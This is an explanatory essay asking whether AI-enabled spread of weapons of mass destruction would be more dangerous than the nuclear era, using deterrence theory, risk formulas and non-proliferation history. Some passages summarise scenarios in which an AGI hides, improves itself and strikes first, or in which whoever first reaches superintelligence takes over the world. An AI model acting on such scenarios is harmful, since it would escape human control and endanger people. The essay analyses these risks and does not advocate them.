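# Would the spread of powerful AI make a world of many weapons of mass destruction more dangerous than the nuclear era?

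## What is being compared with the nuclear era?

A weapon of mass destruction is one that can kill very large numbers of people in a single use. The term traditionally covers nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons. Of these, nuclear weapons have shaped world politics the most. The United States destroyed two Japanese cities with them in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later. The two rivals' arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986 (Bostrom, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, 2019). Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Nine states have them, and as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group or private person has ever had one.

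Some researchers expect artificial intelligence to end that situation. They are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress, including new weapons, in less than ten years.

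The strongest version of the claim is that AGI would make several new kinds of weapons of mass destruction possible within a few years, and that far more actors could build them than ever held nuclear weapons. The threat of retaliation restrained the nuclear states, but it would not restrain all of these new actors, because some would be impossible to trace, some would not mind dying, and some would believe that whoever strikes first will win. This multi-weapon world, in which several kinds of weapons of mass destruction are available at once, would then be more likely to end in catastrophe than the world since 1945.

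Some of the candidate weapons are more speculative than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse list engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized armed drones, nuclear arsenals many times larger than today's, and atomically precise manufacturing (building objects by guiding individual molecules into place). Pathogens and warheads already exist. The drone swarms are an extrapolation from small drones that engineers can build now, and atomically precise manufacturing is mostly speculation. MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast that these weapons would "significantly increase the per-year risk of global catastrophe for many years", though they add that new technology can also protect people.

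Herd (2024) puts the argument more bluntly in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an online essay that assumes people keep control of their AI systems. Herd argues that this would still be dangerous, because any owner of an AGI could order it to hide, improve itself and attack before the others do. The essay likens this to a single-round prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which each player does better by attacking, although all would be better off if nobody did. Herd concedes that humanity has so far survived a fairly similar nuclear standoff, though with only nine participants, and that a handful of governments with AGIs might survive for a while too. The conclusion requires that attack would beat defence and that someone could prepare an attack unseen, but the essay offers no evidence for either.

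### Who would hold the weapons

In the most familiar version of the claim, more states acquire weapons of mass destruction. This is the old worry about proliferation, the spread of a weapon or the ability to make it to more actors. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) argued against the common view that every additional nuclear state adds some chance of a deliberate or accidental launch, and a larger chance if it has a shaky government or a bitter rival next door. He thought that nuclear weapons make their owners cautious, but he was defending a slow spread. He counted seven nuclear states after 35 years, including India and Israel, expected ten or twelve or eighteen some day, and called the slowness fortunate. His argument does not cover dozens of states arming within a few years.

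In a different version, small groups and individuals have the weapons. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, expects nuclear deterrence between states to survive AGI and worries about this version instead. If AGI let people everywhere design and release a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, he writes, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, suggests that so few have tried up to now because mass killing takes both motive and ability, and few people have both. A person able to release a plague probably has a doctorate and a career that they would risk by doing so, but a capable AI system could give the same skill to someone with nothing to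 lose.

Amodei also gives what he considers the best objection. Many violent people are erratic and may lose patience with a project that takes months, even with an AI system guiding every step. A disease is also hard to aim and may infect its maker. He finds this "very flimsy protection", since the motive has to arise only once. Bostrom calls the few actors who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them the "apocalyptic residual", and this version of the claim depends heavily on how many of them there are.

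In the least familiar version, AI developers become strategic actors with a kind of power that only states have had. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* describes technology companies' power as comparable in some respects to that of countries. Gruber (2026) quotes a stronger argument on his weblog, that if AI matters as much as nuclear weapons, Anthropic is building a power base that could rival the US military, and Washington would have every incentive to destroy a company that tried to dictate terms to it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report the most extreme view, held by some writers,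 that the first state or non-state actor to reach superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) could take over the world.

The idea of a company as an independent military power is still speculation, though. Research budgets are not weapons, and a company's offices, staff and data centres are within some government's reach. In June 2026 the US government temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, which showed that it could still impose its terms. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, treats the episode as part of a contest between governments and AI companies over who controls the technology.

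### Deterrence between two states

Nuclear strategists distinguish two ways to discourage an attack, only one of which relies on retaliation. If state A wants a province that belongs to state B, B can fortify the border until A expects an attack to fail, which is denial. Or B can leave the border open and threaten to do A more harm than the province is worth, which is deterrence. Waltz, who called denial "defence", stressed that a purely deterrent force protects nothing and works only by frightening the attacker. For deterrence to work, B must be able to tell who attacked, which strategists call attribution. A must also believe that B would retaliate, and must have something it cannot bear to lose.

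If both states have nuclear missiles and A can destroy all of B's in a surprise attack, A has a disarming first strike, and B cannot carry out its threat to retaliate. If enough of B's missiles would survive to devastate A's cities, B has a second strike. When both states have a second strike, each can destroy the other even after being hit first. This condition is called mutual assured destruction. According to a common view among strategists that Bostrom reports, the superpowers reached it by the mid-1960s, largely because neither could expect to find all of the other's missile submarines.

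A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper in game theory, shows how much work the second strike does. A first strike is worthwhile for A only if the prize is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms B, D is the damage A suffers if it does not, and I is a fixed cost of attacking. Some invented numbers help. Let the province be worth 10 to A, the damage from retaliation 1,000 and the fixed cost 1. If the strike has a 90 per cent chance of working, the prize would have to be worth about 112, so A stays at home. At 99 per cent the figure is just over 11, and A still stays at home. At 99.9 per cent it drops to about 2, and A attacks. Deterrence in this example survives a first strike that would work ninety-nine times in a hundred.

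That result assumes that A is safe as long as it waits, which may not be true in a crisis. With a 90 per cent chance of success, A loses an average of 92 by striking, so it should not strike if it is otherwise safe. But suppose A suspects that B is preparing its own attack, in which A would lose 1,000. If A puts the chance of that attack above 9.2 per cent, striking first has the lower expected loss. B can reason the same way about A, and each side's alarm increases the other's. Striking first for this reason is pre-emption, which Waltz distinguishes from preventive war, in which a stronger state attacks a weaker one before the weaker one catches up.

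*Strategic Preemption* contrasts the nuclear era with a race to build AGI. It argues that the winner of such a race dominates the loser in every domain, so the loser has no second strike. The damage term D then drops out of the calculation, and even the prospect of an enormous disaster deters nobody. This conclusion follows from total dominance, which the model assumes and does not test.

A could also escape B's retaliation with a near-perfect defence against missiles. The offence-defence balance is how the cost of attacking compares with the cost of defending against the attack. If A can add a warhead for less than B must spend to stop it, the balance favours offence. Nuclear weapons favour offence overwhelmingly, and mutual assured destruction depends on this, since a state with a perfect shield would have no retaliation to fear. A weapon that is hard to defend against is therefore not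 always destabilising between A and B. It is far more worrying in the hands of someone who is not deterred by threats of retaliation. Biological weapons may be hard to defend against because, as Amodei points out, an infectious agent spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment take organised effort by large numbers of people. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks, where he thinks defence could keep pace with enough investment.

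### What "more likely" measures

A world of many weapons of mass destruction could be more dangerous than the nuclear era in each year and still less dangerous overall. If the chance of catastrophe is p in every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose, for illustration, that the nuclear era has carried a risk of 1 per cent a year. Over 80 years, the total risk is about 55 per cent. If a multi-weapon world carried a risk of 5 per cent a year for ten years, until defences caught up, the total would be about 40 per cent. If the dangerous period lasted sixteen years, the two totals would be about equal. The length of the dangerous period therefore matters as much as the yearly risk, and a fair comparison has to specify which period it covers.

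Scholars disagree about how likely nuclear war has been. Bostrom cites one estimate, based on a record of near misses, that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. An even chance over the 45 years of the Cold War equals a risk of roughly 1.5 per cent a year. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis alone at between one in three and one in two. Other scholars, including Waltz, have held that the probability was always very low. Eighty years without a nuclear war cannot settle the matter, because a world with a 1 per cent yearly risk would have about a 45 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long.

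MacAskill and Moorhouse separate yearly risk from total risk by imagining the last century running ten times faster. More than one nuclear close call occurs each year, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide on his reply to the Soviet ultimatum. If each close call were as dangerous as before, the yearly risk would be about ten times higher, but the total over the whole sequence would not change. However, people would not think ten times faster, so haste would raise the total as well. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

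Severity is separate from either kind of probability. Bostrom defines civilisational devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50 per cent lasting over a decade. That is a sensible threshold for catastrophe here too. With 8 billion people alive, 15 per cent means 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of population, this is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. The economic threshold is just as demanding, since world output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom chose this level because a disaster of that size might justify drastic changes to how states police and govern.

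The answer could depend on the threshold chosen. Amodei fears a biological attack with casualties "potentially in the millions or more", but an attack that killed five million people would fall far below Bostrom's threshold. If the threshold were one million deaths, small groups would matter much more, and the multi-weapon world would probably look worse than the nuclear era. It could also look worse if the threshold were human extinction. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a catastrophic nuclear winter is unlikely even after a full exchange of today's arsenals. If they are right, the nuclear era has carried little risk of extinction, and even a small risk from an engineered pathogen could exceed it. The comparison is closer at Bostrom's threshold, which a war between the superpowers could plausibly have crossed.

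Where a multi-weapon world would fall on these scales depends first on how many actors hold the weapons and how many distinct weapons exist, because each new holder or weapon adds another way for disaster to happen. It also depends on how easy the weapons are to use, since many people who can obtain a design may be unable to make it work. Motive determines how many of the people who could use the weapons would want to do such damage, and deterrability determines how many of those would hold back for fear of punishment. The outcome also depends on defence, or how much of the harm a society could block or contain once an attack had begun.

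## How does the danger grow with the number of actors and weapons?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

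His main example begins with a real event in September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". This prompted Szilard to think of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. But suppose that a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could have kept the secret only until other physicists, and eventually any inventive science student, worked it out. A government could have closed the physics departments, but some of the expelled students would have guessed why. It could also have tried to confiscate all the glass. In the optimistic version of this "easy nukes" story, extortionists, nihilists and people who just want to see what would happen still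 destroy many cities. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society has declined too far for anyone to build a bomb.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features. States cannot watch their people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone abhors. No world authority can reliably settle the gravest disputes between states. Actors' motives also vary widely. Many pursue money, power and status, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. His remedies, much more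 intensive policing and stronger global governance, would remove the first two features.

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that the urn metaphor makes invention look too random. Engineers develop each technology step by step from related ones, so he thinks researchers could map where the dangerous ones lie and avoid developing them. If he is right, people have a better chance of avoiding a black ball than the metaphor suggests. Such a map would be less useful once many actors had a dangerous technology.

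### Easy weapons and tempting weapons

Two of Bostrom's types of vulnerability directly concern weapons. In a Type-1 vulnerability, mass destruction becomes so easy that someone in the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, will almost certainly cause it. His main example is "easy nukes", a thought experiment in which individuals can build nuclear weapons from common materials. In a Type-2a vulnerability, destruction may be no easier than before, but powerful actors gain a reason to cause it.

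His example of the second type is a Cold War with slightly different technology, in which missile submarines are easy to track, missile launches are hard to detect, and a nuclear blast destroys other warheads over a much wider radius. Neither superpower can be sure of a second strike, so whichever attacks first survives more or less unscathed. Fear alone could start the war, even though the number of nuclear states has not increased.

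The number of actors matters much more for a Type-1 vulnerability than for a Type-2a vulnerability. If only one in a million actors would use a weapon of mass destruction, there would be little cause for alarm when a handful could launch a nuclear first strike, but the result would be disastrous when millions could release a deadly pathogen. A Type-2a vulnerability needs only two actors with ordinary motives and good reason to fear each other. The danger also depends on the relationship between them, and Bostrom remarks that a safe first strike would be far less alarming between countries like Finland and Sweden.

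The more damage a single use of a weapon does, the harder the weapon can be to make and still create a Type-1 vulnerability. In Bostrom's "moderately easy nukes" scenario, five semi-skilled people work for a year to make one bulky device with a yield of a few kilotons. He thinks that the great majority of cities might escape, but that a well-funded group such as al-Qaeda or the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons, would become much more dangerous. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same sort of team works for a year to make a biological agent that kills billions from a single release. Because one success anywhere is enough, he expects that civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

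### The risk formula

Suppose that N actors each have the same chance q of using a weapon catastrophically in any one year, and that no actor's behaviour affects another's. Over T years there are then NT separate chances of disaster, so the earlier formula for a repeated yearly risk gives the chance of at least one use as

1 − (1 − q)^(NT)

The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same formula to estimate how long civilisations last. He also derived the approximation that the risk reaches 50 per cent after about 0.7/(Nq) years. The figures below are illustrations, because nobody has measured q and 0.1 per cent is just a convenient starting value.

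| Actors | Years | Yearly chance per actor | Chance of at least one use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 80 | 0.1% | 51% |
| 9 | 10 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.009% | 9% |

At the same q, 100 actors run a greater risk in ten years than nine actors do in eighty. The last row shows the break-even point, where q has fallen about elevenfold (100/9 ≈ 11.1) and the yearly risk is the same as with nine actors. If the dangerous period is short, q can fall much less and still keep the total risk at the nuclear era's level. Over ten years, 100 actors would reach the same 51 per cent with q at 0.072 per cent, a fall of little more than a quarter.

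Anyone who argues that the spread of weapons is safe therefore has to say how much q falls. Brito and Intriligator (1996) made this point about nuclear weapons in *Proliferation and the Probability of War*. Waltz believed, roughly, that each state becomes less likely to start a nuclear war as more states arm. The argument must also show how much less likely, and Brito and Intriligator thought that most models in economics and political science could not do this.

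Published forecasts suggest that 0.1 per cent is either about right for states or too high. Rethink Priorities, a research group, combined several kinds of estimate and arrived at a 1.1 per cent yearly chance of nuclear war, close to the 0.9 per cent that nine actors at 0.1 per cent each would give. In the survey *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, however, experts put the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at about 5 per cent, and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction, put it at 1 per cent. Spread over nine states and about twenty years, those answers imply a q of roughly 0.03 and 0.006 per cent. With 100 actors over ten years, the total risk would then be about 25 or 5 per cent instead of 63. These forecasts concern governments, which have cities to lose, so they are a poor guide to the q of a terrorist cell.

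The argument from large numbers has misled people before. In his 1960 address *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, C. P. Snow said that a dozen or more states could acquire nuclear weapons in perhaps six years. He thought we knew "with the certainty of statistical truth" that if enough states made enough bombs, some would go off through accident, folly or madness. The political scientist John Mueller lists among the unfulfilled fears of the nuclear age a prediction from the same year that several nuclear weapons were certain to go off within ten years. For a dozen states to make even one explosion 95 per cent likely in a decade, q would have to be about 2.5 per cent, or 25 times the value in the table. Snow's reasoning was valid in the long run, but he did not have the numbers needed to predict an explosion by a given date.

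The formula also gives the chance of at least one use, which equals the chance of catastrophe only if one use is enough to cause it. With 100 actors, ten years and a q of 0.1 per cent, the expected number of uses is one, and the chance of at least one use is 63 per cent. That is also the risk of catastrophe for a weapon like the one in "bio-doom". If it takes five separate attacks to devastate civilisation, the risk is only about 0.4 per cent, but with 1,000 actors it rises to 97 per cent. A weapon of moderate power can therefore seem to pose little threat to civilisation while few people have it, and become almost certain to cause a catastrophe after a tenfold spread.

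### Who counts as an actor

Even for nuclear weapons, N is debatable. Sotos sets it at about two because he counts only the leaders who could end technical civilisation, those of the United States and Russia. Counting nuclear states gives nine today. There were fewer for most of the period, so the 51 per cent in the table is somewhat too high for its chosen q. Counting people who could physically launch a weapon gives a larger number. Bostrom cites evidence that American commanders well below the president had authority to launch during part of the Cold War. During the coup attempt of August 1991, the plotters held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases.

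For biological weapons, Sotos used scientific publications to estimate how many people might be able to exploit some future genetic technique. From 2008 to 2015, more than 1.5 million people were named as authors on papers about genetic techniques, and almost 180,000 had at least five such papers. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred by any threat. If the rate is exactly one in a million, the chance of at least one such person is about 16 per cent in the smaller group and about 79 per cent in the larger. If AI gave the same skill to 100 million people, about a hundred of them would be impossible to deter.

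These figures are crude. Having written five papers does not mean that someone can build a weapon, and Sotos says that far fewer people engineer organisms. The calculation also treats skill and motive as unrelated, whereas Amodei argues that highly trained people usually have too much to lose. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that individuals are becoming more destructive at all. Still, Sotos calculates that if a million people had the means, keeping the risk to 1 per cent over ten years would require a yearly q below one in a billion, which he calls "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature".

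Bostrom doubts that reducing the number of willing attackers would help much. A new weapon might let one person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone, and he treats these possibilities as roughly equally likely. The number of attackers needed to reach his threshold of devastation could therefore be anywhere from one to over a thousand. Halving the number of willing attackers would help only if it left fewer than the number needed, and he guesses that it would cut the risk by 5 or 10 per cent. Ćirković is more hopeful. He argues that totalitarian rule and ideology radicalise many of the willing attackers, so a freer world would have fewer of them, and heavy surveillance could create more.

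### Counting rivalries

Wars between states usually grow out of quarrels, so it may make more sense to count pairs of rivals than single actors. N actors form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so an elevenfold increase from nine actors to 100 would raise the number of pairs almost 138-fold, from 36 to 4,950. If 36 equally dangerous pairs produce a yearly risk of 0.9 per cent, 4,950 such pairs would produce a yearly risk of about 71 per cent.

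That figure is far too high, because most pairs of countries have nothing to fight about. Rethink Priorities estimated a yearly risk of 1.1 per cent, and one pair out of 36, the United States and Russia, accounts for 0.38 points of that, or about a third. The experts in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* also pointed to particular rivalries, such as those between India and Pakistan and between Israel and Iran. A new nuclear state might add almost nothing to the risk if its region is peaceful, but could add a good deal if it has a hostile neighbour. Counting pairs is more useful as a warning about confusion over who launched an attack. With 100 armed actors, a government that has just been attacked has 99 suspects instead of eight.

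Counting pairs can also support the opposite conclusion. Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982), in *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*, assumed that a conflict may turn nuclear when only one side has nuclear weapons, but is unlikely to when both sides fear retaliation. In an imaginary world of 100 states, nine nuclear states form 819 pairs in which only one side is armed. Fifty form 2,500 such pairs, and 100 form none. By this measure, the danger rises at first and then falls to zero as the last states arm.

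The risk falls to zero only because the model assumes there is no risk between two nuclear states. If that risk is small instead, the risks from 4,950 armed pairs still add up. Fear of retaliation also does little to prevent accidents, which Brito and Intriligator thought were probably the main way proliferation affects the risk of nuclear war. The model also doesn't cover groups with no territory to retaliate against. Even if the world were safe once everyone had armed, it would first have to survive the middle of the process, when the number of unequal pairs is highest.

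### What a second weapon adds

How much a second kind of weapon adds to the danger depends on whether motive or capability limits the number of attackers. If a million people could all build weapon A, and ten of them want to kill on a huge scale, there are ten likely attackers. If the same million people learn to build weapon B, there are still ten, and B mostly gives them a choice of method. But if 10,000 people want to kill on that scale, and one in a thousand of them has the skill to build A, then B can add attackers. A alone again gives ten. If B requires a different skill, which a different one in a thousand has, there are twenty likely attackers, and the second weapon doubles the danger.

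Sotos suggests adding up the risks of separate technologies, each with its own number of holders and its own q. If one actor has several technologies, he thinks modeling each one separately and taking the worst result would probably be enough.

Defences can also limit the danger. If a society has a vaccine against A, the ten people who would have used A are harmless until B appears. Sotos compares this to hackers who keep a stock of unknown software flaws, each needing its own repair. A series of weapons, each dangerous only until someone finds a defence, could keep a society at risk for as long as one permanent threat would.

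The nine nuclear states seem to be held back mainly by a lack of motive, since they have had the means of mass destruction for years and have not used them. Another weapon would add little to their q, unless it threatened a rival's second strike and so gave someone a reason to attack. Small groups have probably been limited more by capability. A multi-weapon world should therefore increase the danger from small groups more than from established nuclear powers.

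### When actors are not independent

The formula holds only if actors behave independently. Suppose instead that the 100 actors with a q of 0.1 per cent either all go to war in the same year or all stay at peace. There is then one chance of war each year instead of a hundred, so the risk over ten years is 1 per cent instead of 63 per cent, but all 100 actors fight in any war that comes. For the same average q, correlation makes disasters rarer and larger. The size matters a great deal at a threshold as high as 1.2 billion deaths, because one bomb on one city would fall far short of it, while a general war might reach it.

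Real conflicts lie somewhere between these extremes. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* reports that experts think nuclear conflict is unlikely to start without warning, and that a shooting war between the United States and Russia would at least triple the risk. Years of low risk with a few weeks of very high risk can have the same average risk as years of steady danger.

Not knowing q has a similar effect on the calculated risk. Suppose that q is equally likely to be zero for everyone or 0.2 per cent for everyone. The average is still 0.1 per cent, but the risk from 100 actors over ten years drops from 63 to about 43 per cent, because there is an even chance of no danger. Sotos argues that any spread around the average makes survival less likely, which is true of differences between actors but not of uncertainty about a q that they all share. Differences between actors hardly change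 the total, though. If one of the 100 has a yearly chance of 10 per cent and the rest have none, the risk over ten years is 65 per cent. But such differences do change what a government should do, since it would then need to find and stop only one actor.

A shared defence lowers the risk from every actor at once. One that blocked 91 per cent of attacks would cancel out the rise from nine actors to 100. Sotos warns that inventing a defence is not enough. Unless people can be vaccinated beforehand, someone must detect a new disease, identify it, develop a remedy, manufacture perhaps billions of doses and distribute them before the outbreak takes hold. A shared defence may also fail for everyone at once, a danger that the average share of attacks blocked would not show.

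Societies may also learn from a first disaster, but this helps only if the disaster is small enough to survive. Bostrom expects that the loss of a few great cities would create strong public support for drastic prevention. He also thinks that one such attack would make the idea more familiar everywhere, which could inspire imitators. A first attack could therefore raise or lower q. In "bio-doom", the first attack may leave no functioning government to learn from it.

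Steady improvement makes a large difference even without a disaster. In *The Probability of Nuclear War*, Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) showed that if the yearly probability of nuclear war falls by a constant proportion each year, the total probability stays below 1 over any length of time. Suppose 100 actors each start with a q of 0.1 per cent. If q falls by 10 per cent a year, the risk over all future time is about 63 per cent, the same as for ten years with no improvement. If q halves every year, the risk is about 18 per cent. But Avenhaus and colleagues found that if the proportional reduction itself shrinks at a constant rate, the total probability again approaches 1.

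## Why did nuclear weapons spread to only nine states?

Far fewer states have nuclear weapons than well-informed people once feared. President Kennedy (1963) warned in *The President's News Conference* of 21 March that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He thought a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. There were six in 1970 and seven in 1975, and there are nine today.

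Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and he feared these numbers if the talks failed. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban that August, but it still allowed underground tests. India, Pakistan and North Korea all later tested underground, so the ban is unlikely to explain much of the gap between the 25 nuclear states he feared and the actual nine.

### How many states tried

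Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counted 31 states that at least explored the idea of a nuclear weapons programme. Sixteen or seventeen launched one (two published summaries of the paper differ), and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. South Africa, which built six warheads in secret and dismantled them around 1990, is the only one of the ten that has disarmed. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up nuclear warheads, but had inherited them when the Soviet Union broke up. Bell (2023) counts these three states' disarmament among the successes of American policy.

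Most of the spread happened early. Gheorghe, in a 2019 article on the trade in nuclear technology, counts seven new nuclear states between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one, North Korea, between 1991 and 2014. No state has joined since. Programmes also became slower and more likely to fail. Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, found that all seven states that began a dedicated weapons project before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that had begun one since then, three had succeeded, after about 17 years on average, six had failed, and Iran's case was still open. If knowledge had been the main obstacle, the later projects should have been quicker.

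Many states also had the means to make bomb material but did not build a bomb. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) found that 31 countries (not the same 31 as Bleek's) had some capacity to enrich uranium or separate plutonium at some time between 1939 and 2012. Ten of them built weapons, and the other 21 did not. Some of the 21 had only laboratory-sized plants, so fewer than 21 could have produced a bomb quickly.

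### Bomb material and the skill to make it

According to Carlson (2022), the difficulty of enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel is still a major obstacle to proliferation. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and weapons designers usually want it enriched to about 90 per cent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants around the world, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb. To get that much, a state has to process at least three and a half tonnes of natural uranium and separate two isotopes whose weights differ by little more than 1 per cent. The alternative is plutonium, which forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor. To extract it, the state needs a reprocessing plant, where workers behind heavy shielding dissolve the intensely radioactive spent fuel and separate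 out the plutonium.

Reactors are also hard to hide, which gives other states time to respond, though they don't always use it well. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, describes how American intelligence spotted a North Korean reactor in 1982, two years after construction began, but realised only in 1984 that it was a larger type suited to making plutonium. By the time the United States had organised international pressure in 1992, North Korea had probably separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

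Enrichment is easier to hide. A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder that separates uranium isotopes by weight, and a centrifuge plant emits almost nothing that satellites or other sensors could detect. Miller cites research by Scott Kemp, who concluded that a country with fairly modest technical skill could build centrifuges itself, and that most countries that did so escaped detection. The need for large, visible plants therefore limited the spread of nuclear weapons more in the 1950s than it does now.

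Money seems to have mattered less than one might expect. China built a bomb while recovering from a famine, but oil-rich Iraq and Libya failed. Hymans thinks the main difference was management. A bomb project needs many highly trained people to cooperate, solve unfamiliar problems and report bad news. Even Stalin left his physicists considerable professional independence. Most later projects were in states with weak civil services. Leaders there tried to hurry scientists with threats and bribes, and the scientists learned to hide mistakes and blame each other. Hymans argues that pushing harder made these programmes produce less.

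The argument also applies to states that tried to buy nuclear technology. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan sold it to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya bought everything Khan offered but could not make it work. When Libya abandoned the project in 2003, IAEA inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates.

North Korea is a difficult case for Hymans's argument. He pointed out in 2012 that North Korea's first test had fizzled and its second had not worked properly either. The country has since carried out four more tests and built an arsenal under one of the most coercive governments in the world. Bad management can delay a determined state for many years without stopping it from building weapons.

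### The treaty, the inspectors and the suppliers

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and receive access to civil nuclear technology in return. They also accept IAEA safeguards, which are inspections and material accounting meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. The treaty's weakness is that it permits enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes, so a state can openly build most of what it needs for a bomb before deciding whether to make one.

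Miller's evidence suggests that civil nuclear power has been less dangerous than it sounds. Twenty-eight states had nuclear energy programmes between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued a weapon. Of the 17 states that did pursue one from 1954 onwards, only Argentina already had a working power reactor when it started, and scholars dispute whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb. Miller's explanation is that a civil programme attracts attention. It gives foreign intelligence agencies reactors, scientists and purchases to watch, and it usually brings inspectors, so a government that wants a secret bomb may do better without a civil programme.

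For a long time, inspectors looked mainly at what governments showed them. Hymans believes the treaty became a formidable obstacle only in the 1990s, after the discovery of Iraq's hidden plants, when inspectors began acting "less like tourists and more like detectives". Proliferation had started to slow at least 20 years earlier, so he thinks the treaty cannot be the whole explanation.

Export controls came into use closer to the time of the slowdown. In the 1950s and 1960s, several countries competed to sell reactors and reprocessing technology, so buyers could play them off against each other and often win weaker conditions on how they used the technology. Gheorghe calculates that a buyer with ten possible suppliers could choose 210 different groups of four to bid against one another. After India's 1974 test, the United States and the Soviet Union helped create the Nuclear Suppliers Group,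 a cartel of exporters that restricted sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants. Around the same time, the United States opposed planned sales to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. According to Miller, it at least partly succeeded in every case, either stopping the sale or tightening the safeguards.

### Protection, punishment and weak demand

An alliance can remove a state's reason for wanting nuclear weapons. If the United States credibly promises to defend West Germany, with nuclear weapons if necessary, West Germany gains less by building its own. Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, argue that a state whose ally reliably protects all its security interests should not be willing to pay for a nuclear programme. The ally can also threaten to withdraw its protection if the state tries to build a bomb. The United States has used both promises of protection and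 threats to withdraw it to discourage its allies from building nuclear weapons.

Sanctions are harder to judge from the historical record. They have rarely stopped a weapons programme that was already under way, but Bell credits American sanctions policy with deterring states from starting one, which is almost impossible to observe. The governments most afraid of sanctions never start, so sanctions fall on those that mind them least. Civil nuclear power makes a country more vulnerable to sanctions because most reactors depend on imports. When Miller was writing, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor.

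To work, the threat of sanctions also needs a believable promise to leave a state alone if it complies. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in a 2019 article that the United States had made that promise much less believable through its treatment of Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya. It added that a government that expects punishment whatever it does has little reason to change course.

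Military strikes have a mixed record. Israel's 2007 bombing of a secret reactor site in Syria apparently set that country's nuclear programme back badly, but its 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor had the opposite effect. Hymans thinks violence tends to unite scientists behind leaders they would otherwise resent. Sabotage, such as the Stuxnet computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment in 2010, carries some of the same risk.

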